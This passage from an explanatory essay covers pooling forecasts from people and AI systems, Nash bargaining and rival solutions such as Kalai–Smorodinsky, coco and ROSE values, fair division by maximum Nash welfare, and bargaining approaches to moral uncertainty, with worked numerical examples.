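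*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why. It analyzed four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people for tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. For forecasts made a month before the outcome was known, averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by canceling random errors. It also worsened the score by about 0.02, mainly because averages tend to be too close to 50%. This happens because someone whose best estimate is 95% can err much further down than up. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log odds avoided most of this loss.

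The most accurate statistical method in that study usually extremized its forecasts too, but it did worse than the stretched average when nearly all the forecasters were on the same team. This fits the example of the instruments, because teammates had already shared much of their information.

One comparison used about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and gave more weight to recent forecasts. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, better than the median's 0.121 and the average's 0.122. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score only to 0.115 and worsened the logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. The site's forecasters were much less underconfident after 2020 than before, so a power that suits old questions may be too high for new ones.

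### Pooling AI forecasts

Extremizing has also improved AI systems' forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten separate forecasts for each question. A single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten improved this to 0.1140. Extremizing the geometric mean of odds with Neyman and Roughgarden's power improved it to 0.1085, and extremizing the plain average to 0.1076. Extremizing mattered more than the choice of mean. It works only if most forecasts are already on the right side of 50%, since it makes the others worse.

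The choice of mean matters more when some runs fail. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* discusses a system that substitutes 50% for a failed run. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the average is 86%, while the geometric mean of odds corresponds to about 91%.

Confident mistakes can reverse this advantage. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models without web access about 94 events that happened after their training data ended. The average of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, the median had 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than both. All three were worse than saying 50% every time. The geometric mean preserves more of the forecasters' confidence, which makes the combined forecast less accurate when that confidence is misplaced.

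A logistic regression, with model weights fitted on 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from any of those nine lowered the group's forecast. Negative weights are a reasonable way to use a biased instrument, but they are a poor model of a coalition, since few members would join a group that moved away from their beliefs.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found that learned weights helped, but they did not allow negative weights. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, so that the members of each group had answered the same questions, and tested whether two weaker forecasters combined could match the best in their group. With equal weights, 6.2% of the 1,121 pairs matched the best forecaster by averaging probabilities, and 4.6% by averaging log odds. With learned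 weights, these figures rose to 28.1% and 7.5%.

Linear pooling's better result may be partly due to the learned weights, which didn't have to add up to one. The method could therefore correct forecasters who systematically gave probabilities that were too high or too low, as well as give some forecasters more weight than others. Averaging log odds with learned weights can make forecasts more or less extreme, but it leaves a pair of 50% forecasts at 50%, while the linear version can turn them into 40%.

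## What would the parts agree to if they bargained?

Members who agree on every forecast may still want different things, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each should get. One way to settle this is to ask what they would all accept if any of them could refuse. John Nash gave this question its standard form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950).

A bargaining problem for two people consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities they could reach by agreement and, as in Harsanyi's theorem, is convex. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they don't agree, and either can bring it about by refusing. Nash assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled, know each other's preferences, and can't affect each other's well-being without consent.

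His solution is the feasible agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from an agreement and d₁ and d₂ are those at the disagreement point, it maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of only 56. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter. Because the product depends on proportions like these, it doesn't require an exchange rate between the two men's utilities.

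### Why the product?

Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- **Pareto optimality.** The bargainers choose a Pareto optimal agreement.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the bargainers leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Rescaling or shifting either utility function doesn't change the agreement.
- **Contraction independence.** If some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the bargainers keep it.

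Contraction independence often goes by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.

The product rule meets all four conditions, and a short proof shows that no other rule does:

1. Shift the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and rescale them so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this.
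2. No feasible point now has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could mix a small chance of it with a large chance of (1, 1), and the product would be above 1.
3. Enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric square that has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In this larger problem, symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1).
4. Remove the added options. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by contraction independence the bargainers keep it.

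Dropping the symmetry condition allows the parties to differ in bargaining power. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes the resulting rules, which raise each party's gain to the power of its weight and then multiply the results. If the weights add up to one, this product is the weighted geometric mean of the gains.

### Four ways to divide a cake

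Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and neither gets any if they don't agree. Bob's utility equals his share. Alice is more cautious about risk, and her utility is the square root of her share. If her utility is x, she has x² of the cake and Bob's utility is 1 − x². The product of their utilities, x(1 − x²), is largest where 1 − 3x² = 0, so x is about 0.577 and Alice gets a third of the cake.

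Three alternatives are well known. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) characterized a rule under which each bargainer gains the same fraction of the most they could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. The egalitarian rule gives both the largest equal gain, and the utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of utilities. The last column below shows what happens if we double Bob's utilities, which doesn't change his preferences.

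| Rule | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Alice's utility after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.781 |
| **Utilitarian** | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules are not scale invariant, and doubling Bob's utilities changes Alice's share of the cake in opposite directions. Bob now seems to get more from each slice, so the egalitarian rule raises Alice's share from 38% to 61% to keep their gains equal. The utilitarian rule cuts her share from 25% to 6%, because giving cake to Bob now seems to add more to the total. Both rules therefore need an exchange rate between the two people's utilities. The utilitarian rule also doesn't take the disagreement point into account, so it can select an agreement that one member would rather refuse.

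The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps scale invariance but gives up contraction independence. Suppose the rule gives Alice 38.2% of the cake, and a new regulation then forbids her to have more than that. The most she could get is now lower, so the rule cuts her share to about 23%. This seems odd, since the regulation only rules out shares larger than the one she was already getting.

Equally oddly, the Nash solution can leave one person worse off when new options appear, even if some of them are better for both people. Suppose the best agreement available gives Alice and Bob 0.75 each, and either could get at most 1. New options then appear, including one that gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.7, and some that give both more than 0.75. Neither person's maximum has changed, but the Nash solution moves to the agreement that gives Bob 0.7, because it has the highest product. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced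 contraction independence with a condition that rules this out. If the new options lie on a straight line between (0, 1) and (1, 0.7), their rule gives both people about 0.77.

The choice between these two rules therefore depends on whether unused options should matter. Contraction independence seems more plausible for people who have already weighed all their options and settled on one, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition seems more plausible for people who expect to share in any new opportunity. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when people can break it at a cost. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of money, depending on the society's technology.

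Alice gets only a third of the cake under the Nash solution because she dislikes risk. If her utility were proportional to her share, as Bob's is, she would get half. Kıbrıs notes that under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a bargainer generally does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Alice therefore has a reason to pretend to be bolder than she is. If both people's attitudes to risk are private, each does best under the Nash rule by claiming to be as bold as possible, and they split the cake equally.

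### Where the sum and the equal split meet

Garrabrant found another argument for the Nash solution. Some rescaling of everyone's utilities always makes the Nash point a solution under both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

In the cake example, dividing Alice's utility by 0.577 and Bob's by 0.667 makes both equal 1 at the Nash point. On these scales, no split of the cake gives a total above 2, so the Nash point satisfies the utilitarian rule. It also satisfies the egalitarian rule, because no split gives both people more than 1.

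The reason is that when both utilities equal 1, a small percentage change in either equals a small absolute change. At the maximum of the product, no small move can give one person a percentage gain larger than the other's percentage loss. So after the rescaling, no small move can increase the sum, and because the feasible set is convex, no large move can either. Since the sum can't rise above 2, the two people can't both have more than 1. The argument also works for more people and for unequal weights. If everyone must end up with the same rescaled utility, only the Nash point maximizes the sum.

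This is one possible source of Harsanyi's weights. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain, so Alice's is about 1.73 and Bob's is 1.5. But we can calculate these weights only after finding the Nash point, and they change with the options, so the Nash rule conflicts with the independence axiom. The theorem also won't persuade someone who thinks we can compare Alice's and Bob's utilities directly. That person would think the scales on which Alice and Bob gain equally were chosen just to produce the Nash point.

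### Offers and counteroffers

Nash's conditions describe the agreement but not how anyone reaches it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a game in which two people take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other accept. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986), the bargainers settle either because they are impatient or because they fear that the talks will break down.

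Suppose there is a 10% risk of breakdown after every rejection. When Alice proposes, she offers Bob 90% of the utility he would get from his own proposal, and when Bob proposes, he offers Alice 90% of what she would get from hers. Both proposals therefore have the same product of utilities. Alice's proposal gives her 0.608 and Bob's gives her 0.547, and the product is 0.383 in each case. If the risk is 1%, the proposals give her 0.580 and 0.574. As the risk shrinks, they approach 0.577 from either side, because two points with the same product can meet only where the product is largest.

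This is good support for the Nash solution, since the players don't care about symmetry or contraction independence. But Binmore and colleagues stress that the modeler has to choose the right disagreement point. If workers on strike settle because they fear the company will close, the disagreement point is what both sides get after it closes. If they settle because strikes are expensive, it is what both sides get while the strike lasts.

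Bargainers might also disagree about which rule is fair. Alice would prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives her more cake, and Bob would prefer the utilitarian one. Kıbrıs describes a game by the economist Eric van Damme in which each player names a rule. If the rules conflict, the players rule out any option that gives either of them more than he or she asked for, then apply both rules again to the remaining options. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash's.

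### Bargaining in the laboratory

In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tested whether people bargain as Nash's theory predicts. Pairs of participants divided lottery tickets that determined each person's chance of winning a prize, and the two prizes could differ in value. Since each person's expected utility is proportional to their chance of winning, the Nash solution is an equal split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

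Participants who knew only their own prize tended to divide the tickets about equally. When both knew both prizes, they moved toward equal expected winnings by giving more tickets to the person with the smaller prize. Roth and Keith Murnighan later used prizes of $20 and $5, so equal expected winnings required giving 80% of the tickets to the person with the $5 prize. When that person knew both prizes, agreements clustered around that split as well as around 50–50.

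These results count against scale invariance as a description of how people bargain. In Nash's model, learning the size of someone else's prize doesn't change the outcome, but many participants used that information to compare their gains.

### Side payments

Money can also change what the bargainers can agree on. Nash's paper ends with the case in which money is a good measure of both people's utilities. Suppose the numbers for Bill and Jack are in dollars. They should then make the trades with the highest total gain, $18, and use cash to split it into $9 each. Under the Nash solution, the availability of cash therefore raises Jack's gain from $5 under barter to $9, but lowers Bill's from $12 to $9.

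*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that leaving out side payments misstates the feasible set. Suppose Alice and Bob must split 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. But if Bob can pay Alice, this split isn't Pareto optimal, because he could buy Alice's 50 tokens for a dollar and both would gain.

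Scale invariance hides the opportunity by treating the claim that Bob cares a billion times more about each token as a choice of units. The split of tokens cannot show that the claim means more than this, but an offer of money can, because if Alice accepts, we learn what she would give up the tokens for.

The essay's own solution is for Bob to take all the tokens and give Alice half of the $1 billion. A commenter objected that this gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate. The author replied that none of the money would exist without both people's consent, and that if Bob had paid to acquire his ability, they should reimburse him before splitting the rest.

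The case for including side payments seems right, but it doesn't show that the split should be equal. Bob gets $500 million with or without them, so allowing them benefits only Alice. If each already owned 50 tokens and could walk away with them, the Nash solution would give Bob $750 million and Alice $250 million. The total is the same, and only the disagreement point has changed.

### Paying people not to hurt you

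A bargainer who can choose the disagreement point can use it to get a larger share. Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. They take $5 each. Now suppose Bob commits in advance that, if the talks fail, he will do something that costs Alice $4 and himself $1. The disagreement point becomes (−4, −1), so agreeing leaves them $15 better off in total than not agreeing, and each should gain $7.50 over the disagreement point. Alice ends up with $3.50 and Bob with $6.50.

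Bob gains from any threat that would hurt Alice more than it would hurt him. His gain is half the difference between the two harms, and he never has to carry out the threat.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to situations like this. Each player first commits to a threat, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. Both players know they will then apply the Nash solution, so they each pick the threat that leads to the best agreement for themselves. The commitment has to be binding, because once the talks have failed, Bob would rather keep his dollar than carry out his threat.

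### The coco value

Side payments make the calculation simple. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
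| **First at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $400 in total. They could earn $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, but he would want compensation.

Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each vendor gets half of their combined earnings, which is at most $340 each. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between his own earnings and the other's, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. Both do best in this part by going to the beach, which gives the first vendor $100 and the second −$100. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. To reach these totals, the first vendor works at the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

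They call the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. With side payments, it coincides with Nash's solution for variable threats and with other solutions that economists proposed separately. It also gives $3.50 and $6.50 in the example with Bob's threat. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) shows that the coco value and Nash's solution are connected even without money. It splits bargaining solutions in a similar way and proves that Nash's is the only one that fits the resulting condition and adjusts properly to changes of scale.

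The coco value assumes binding agreements and players who value money in proportion to its amount. Kalai and Kalai show that it is the only rule that meets five conditions, one of which is that giving a player an extra strategy never lowers that player's value. This condition is sensible when the strategy is a new place to sell hot dogs, but less so when it is a way to burn down the other vendor's cart.

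*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, points out that if both players expect to split the surplus over some fallback, each does best by choosing the fallback that maximizes his own payoff minus the other's. Players who follow the coco value therefore have a reason to invest in better ways to hurt each other.

### Making threats worthless

Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". It is easiest to understand when one person acts and the other can only pay. Suppose Bob has three possible uses for his garden, with these values in dollars:

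| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant trees** | 3 | 9 |
| **Play the drums** | 4 | −6 |
| **Burn rubbish** | −1 | −20 |

Planting trees has the highest total value, $12. Under the coco value, Bob's fallback is to burn rubbish, because it hurts Alice so much more than it hurts him. She has to pay him $12.50 to plant trees, which leaves him with $15.50 and her with a loss of $3.50. Under the ROSE value, Bob's fallback is what he would do for his own benefit, which is to play the drums. Alice pays him $1 to plant trees, so he gets $4 and she gets $8.

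Diffractor proved that for games of this type, only the ROSE value meets five conditions: Pareto optimality, at least as much for each player as they can guarantee alone, no effect from duplicate options, no loss to Bob from having more options, and no effect from giving players costless ways to destroy each other's utility. In the garden, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose Bob can only plant trees or choose a new option that gives him $4 and Alice $8. He can guarantee himself $4 and she can guarantee herself $8. The total is at most $12, so these must be their payoffs.
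2. Give Bob costless ways to destroy any amount of either person's utility. By the last condition, the payoffs stay the same.
3. Add the drums and the burning. Each is equivalent to the new option with some utility destroyed, so they are duplicates and change nothing.
4. Remove the new option and the destructive powers. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than $4, but he can still guarantee $4 with the drums. Alice gets the remaining $8.

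If both people can act, the ROSE value averages two versions of the game, one with each player moving first. The first player commits to a strategy and gives the second just enough to make him cooperate instead of pursuing his own interest. The second player can then propose the plan with the highest total, guarantee the first player what she would have extracted, and keep the rest. Diffractor does not have an equally satisfying uniqueness proof for this case.

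ROSE does not remove every incentive to threaten. Alice may still benefit from a strategy that hurts Bob only if he refuses her terms, but her reward depends on how much she would gain from those terms, not on how much she could hurt him. Diffractor later reported a candidate solution that provably avoids this problem, though much of the theory was still unfinished. Without side payments, a problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which to use.

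A more basic objection is that ROSE can underpay people who do something useful. If a baker has a loaf he would otherwise throw away, Alice owes him only a cent for it, even if she values it at $10. He could protect himself by getting her to agree on a price before he bakes, but that price would only just cover his costs.

A bargainer can also resist unfair demands without adopting a new solution. Yudkowsky suggested accepting them with a probability just low enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Bob thinks a fair split of $100 is 50–50, and Alice insists on $60 for herself. If Bob accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, Alice can expect slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by insisting. Bob can expect about $33. If Alice sincerely believes her offer is fair, this is much better for him than always refusing.

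All of these methods need a way to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal. A supplier who stops delivering may lose $1 and cost his customer $4, just as Bob would by carrying out his threat, but most people would say the supplier is free to stop. The difference is what each side was entitled to expect without a deal, which the payoffs don't include. For companies, contracts and property law often settle that question. It is much less clear what a person's desire for rest would be entitled to if it broke off talks with her ambition.

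## Does bargaining give good answers for sharing goods and for moral doubt?

Entitlements are clearer when people divide an inheritance than when one person's desires conflict. The heirs usually have equal claims, and nobody gets anything if they can't agree, so getting nothing is a natural disagreement point. The Nash solution then picks the allocation with the highest product of the heirs' utilities, which economists call maximum Nash welfare. Moral doubt is a harder test for bargaining, because it is unclear what the disagreement point between two moral theories would be.

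### A lamp, a rug and a piano

Suppose Alice and Bob inherit three items, and each divides 100 points among them to show what they are worth.

| | Lamp | Rug | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Bob** | 5 | 40 | 55 |

There are eight ways to allocate the items. One has the highest sum of points, another the highest minimum and a third the highest product:

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Points | Sum | Minimum | Product |
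|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Rug, piano | 20, 95 | **115** | 20 | 1,900 |
| Lamp, rug | Piano | 50, 55 | 105 | **50** | 2,750 |
| Lamp, piano | Rug | 70, 40 | 110 | 40 | **2,800** |

Maximizing the sum leaves Alice with only the lamp. She would rather have Bob's items, and she would still envy him if he lost either one. Maximizing the product leaves Bob with only the rug. He envies Alice, but he would not if she lost the piano, because he prefers his rug to her lamp.

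In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, first presented in 2016, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved that the product rule's allocations are always Pareto optimal and "envy-free up to one good". The second property means that if one person envies another's bundle, removing a single item from that bundle would end the envy. Some envy is unavoidable, as when two people want the only item. Taking turns to pick also limits envy to one item, but it can miss swaps that both people would welcome.

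The proof shows that if someone envies more than this, moving one item raises the product. In the first allocation, Alice would still envy Bob if he lost either his rug or his piano. The item to move is the one for which Bob loses the fewest points per point Alice gains. This is the piano, for which he loses 55/50 = 1.1 points, compared with 40/30 = 1.33 for the rug.

1. Because the piano is the cheapest item in this sense, it makes up no more of the bundle's value for Bob (55/95, or 58%) than for Alice (50/80, or 62.5%).
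2. Alice would envy Bob even without the piano, so his bundle is worth more to her (80) than her lamp and the piano together (70). Bob's loss is therefore less than 50/70, or 71%.
3. Getting the piano raises Alice's utility from 20 to 70. Bob would have to lose 71% to cancel this out, and he loses less, so the product goes up.

The minimum rule arguably does better in this example, because nobody envies anybody if Alice has the lamp and the rug and Bob has the piano. But that rule, like the egalitarian rule for dividing a cake, depends on the scale of each person's numbers. If all of Alice's numbers were five times as large, the minimum rule would give her only the lamp, while the product rule's result would stay the same.

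### Shopping with equal budgets

Envy can disappear completely if people can share every item, for example by dividing up the hours at the piano. Suppose Alice and Bob each get $100 of play money, and prices are set so that everything sells when each buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle. If the value of a share is proportional to its size, this market always produces the allocation that maximizes Nash welfare.

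In the example, the product is highest when Alice gets the lamp and 66% of the piano, and Bob gets the rug and the other 34%. Alice then has 53.2 points and Bob has 58.5. To find the prices, take the percentage of the owner's points that each whole item would provide:

- **Lamp:** 20/53.2, or $38.
- **Rug:** 40/58.5, or $68.
- **Piano:** 50/53.2 for Alice and 55/58.5 for Bob, or $94 either way.

Each person gets 100% of their points from their purchases, so each spends exactly $100. The piano has to cost both of them the same. If an extra hour raised Alice's total by a larger percentage than it lowered Bob's, giving her the hour would increase the product.

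Calculating this market and then giving each shared item to one of the people sharing it would be convenient, but can leave too much envy. Caragiannis and colleagues found a case in which every way of assigning the shared items leaves someone who would envy another person's share even without any one of its items.

### Is any other rule as fair?

Caragiannis and colleagues developed a version of the product rule for Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly. One user, who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture with his brothers, had complained about the site's previous method. When he tried that method on three people who valued five items equally, it gave one person three items and the others one each. The product rule gives two people two items and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit adopted it in May 2016.

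*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) showed that no rule that maximizes a function of people's utilities, other than the product rule, always limits envy to one good, under mild conditions on the function. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proved that the product rule is still the only one that always meets the limit when the limit is loosened so that eliminating envy may require removing 10 or even 1,000 goods.

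For example, suppose there are 30 identical coins, each worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The minimum rule gives Alice 10 and Bob 20, so she envies him until 10 of his coins are removed. With 300 coins, 100 must be removed, and this number grows without limit as the number of coins increases. The sum rule gives Alice every coin, while the product rule always splits them equally.

This result is less impressive when everyone must distribute the same number of points, as on Spliddit. Alice and Bob would then value the coins equally, and the minimum rule would also split them equally. Celine and colleagues also mention a rule based on harmonic numbers (1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) that limits envy to one good whenever utilities are whole numbers and can produce a higher total.

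Another test of fairness is the maximin share, which is what someone could be sure of getting by sorting the items into one bundle per person and taking the worst bundle. Bob could be sure of 45 by putting the lamp with the rug, but the product rule gives him only 40. With two people, the rule guarantees only 62% of this share, and the guarantee falls as the number of people grows. But in more than 95% of 1,281 real cases from Spliddit, everyone got at least their full share, and nobody in any of the cases got less than three quarters of it.

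### Lies, hard sums and zeros

Bob can get the piano by moving one point from the rug to the piano in his report. If he reports 39 for the rug and 56 for the piano, giving him the piano yields a product of 50 × 56 = 2,800, while giving him the rug yields 70 × 39 = 2,730. He ends up with something worth 55 to him instead of 40. No rule can fully solve this problem, because truthfulness, fairness and efficiency conflict when people can give items any values they like, according to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*. If people can only say whether they want each item, the product rule with a suitable way of breaking ties achieves all three, and even a group that lies together can't gain.

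Finding the highest product is also NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every large problem. Chaudhury, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *On Fair Division for Indivisible Items*, gave a fast method that gets within a factor of 1.445 of the best geometric mean, but approximations can lose the exact guarantee about envy. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives an algorithm that finds a Pareto optimal allocation with envy limited to one good without maximizing the product, and it is fast as long as the numbers people report aren't too large. The difficulty of maximizing the product hardly matters for families, since Spliddit's program can divide 150 items among 50 people in under 30 seconds.

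The zero point is a more basic problem. If three people share two items, somebody gets nothing and every product is zero. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore first find the largest group whose members can all get something, and then maximize the product within that group. It can also be unclear what should count as zero, and the mathematics doesn't settle which choice is fair. Suppose Alice's parents gave her a clock years ago that is worth 100 points to her. If the family counts the clock, the highest product is 120 × 95 = 11,400, which comes from giving her only the lamp. If the family ignores the clock, she gets the piano as well.

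### When moral theories disagree

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but can't decide between two moral theories. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children abroad is worth five times as much as one spent on local soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true.

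The most popular proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral doubt like doubt about facts. Jane scores each option by how strongly each theory supports it, then averages the scores, weighted by her credences. Suppose each theory gives a score of 500 to donating all her money to its favorite cause and 100 to donating it all to the other. Deworming then gets 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340 and soup kitchens get 260, so she should give everything to deworming.

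But if we double all the second theory's scores, soup kitchens win by 460 to 380. Neither theory determines whether Jane should double them. Adding up Alice's and Bob's utilities raised the same problem, and it may be worse for theories that don't use the same moral concepts.

A theory with extremely high stakes can also outweigh all the others, even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose a donor is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets, but gives a tiny credence to a religion in which converting people saves them from eternal damnation. If saving a soul has enough value in that religion, she maximizes the average by spending everything on missionaries. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though some think it is correct.

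### Letting the theories bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution instead. Each theory is a bargainer whose power is Jane's credence in it. If pᵢ is her credence in theory i, uᵢ(a) is that theory's score for option a, and dᵢ is its score for the disagreement point, she chooses the option that maximizes

Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

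Doubling a theory's scores now doesn't change the answer. Dividing a theory into two identical versions and splitting Jane's credence between them doesn't change it either, though it could if she simply followed her favorite theory. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome by each theory's standards, Jane gives 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

Many people would want to split their donations this way, but the method doesn't seem to recommend it for the right reason. It rates the split no higher than having Jane give everything to one cause, chosen by a lottery with a 60% chance of deworming, because each theory's expected score is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to gamble with them.

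The disagreement point is difficult too. Theories don't literally walk out of talks, so someone has to choose what would happen if they did. One of the paper's examples shows how much this can matter. Abdullah is choosing between four grant applications, and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans:

| | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash for poor families** | 10 | 10 |
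| **Vegan leaflets** | 20 | 0 |
| **Disease eradication** | 15 | 9 |
| **Random drug tests on rats** | −50 | 0 |

Nobody should fund the rat experiments, because cash is better on both theories, but the rat application can still change which of the other applications Abdullah funds. Suppose he finds the theories equally likely and sets the disagreement point at the lowest score on each. Without the rat application, these scores are 10 and 0. Disease eradication then wins with gains of 5 and 9, because cash gains nothing on the first theory. With the rat application, the lowest scores are −50 and 0. Cash then wins, because the product of its gains, 60 × 10, is more than disease eradication's 65 × 9.

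Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by taking the lowest scores among only the Pareto optimal options. But they find no choice of disagreement point that is clearly right, and some choices bring fanaticism back. Suppose Abdullah has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and has to choose between their favorite options. The unlikely theory gets its way completely if disagreement would be bad enough for the likely one. If disagreement is no worse for the unlikely theory than losing the choice, it has to be worse than losing for the likely theory by more than 99 times the difference in value between the two options on that theory. This case is extreme, but it shows that a high credence doesn't guarantee a strong bargaining position.

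### A market between theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the disagreement point by imagining that each theory owns a share of Jane's money in proportion to her credence in it. If bargaining fails, Jane spends each share as that theory recommends. She therefore splits her money 60–40 unless some other plan is better according to both theories. Tossing a coin for the whole sum doesn't meet that test, so she keeps the split.

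Sometimes another plan is better than splitting the money. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which she should help to create more happy people and one on which creating anybody is wrong. If she splits her money, half goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. Say that on each theory, spending all the money is worth 10 if it goes to the cause that theory supports, −10 if it goes to the opposite cause and 3 if it goes to nets. Splitting it is then worth 0 on both theories, and nets are worth 3. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

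This approach also limits how much a demanding theory can require. In one example, George has saved up for his dream car, but gives a little credence to a theory on which he must donate the money. His main theory allows him to buy the car or donate. If he maximizes expected choiceworthiness, even slight doubt may oblige him to donate all the money, because donating is permissible on both theories. In the moral market, he has to donate only the demanding theory's share of the money.

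These results are attractive, but they follow largely from the assumption that each theory owns a share of the money. Someone who doesn't already think that donations should match credences is given little reason to accept that assumption. The approach also suits money better than choices that can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a chance of deciding in proportion to its credence, or choosing the option that such a lottery would make most likely. They disagree among themselves about whether a 10% chance of pushing the man is acceptable.

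### One decision or two?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The scores below list utilitarianism first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
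| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Utilitarianism slightly favors killing one person over letting two die, but gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common sense slightly favors helping the homeless over reducing extinction risk, but gives much more weight to not killing. If Jenny considers both decisions together, the obvious compromise is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on each theory. With the disagreement point at −10 for each theory, this is also the Nash solution.

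If she takes the decisions separately, she loses the compromise. Each decision has only two options, one favoured by each theory, so the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score on each theory is 0 instead of 9. Neither decision, taken alone, shows that it matters more under one theory than under the other.

The only complete remedy is to bargain once over every choice Jenny will ever face, which is impossible in practice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories have a fixed exchange rate, because Jenny can then add up the scores for each decision separately.

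Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should bargain over all the plans she can decide on now. She can easily settle both questions at once, so she should take the compromise. They add that some versions of expected choiceworthiness have a similar problem, because they set the exchange rate by comparing the spread of each theory's scores. Their reply works for Jenny, but it doesn't help someone who didn't foresee the second decision and faces it a year later.

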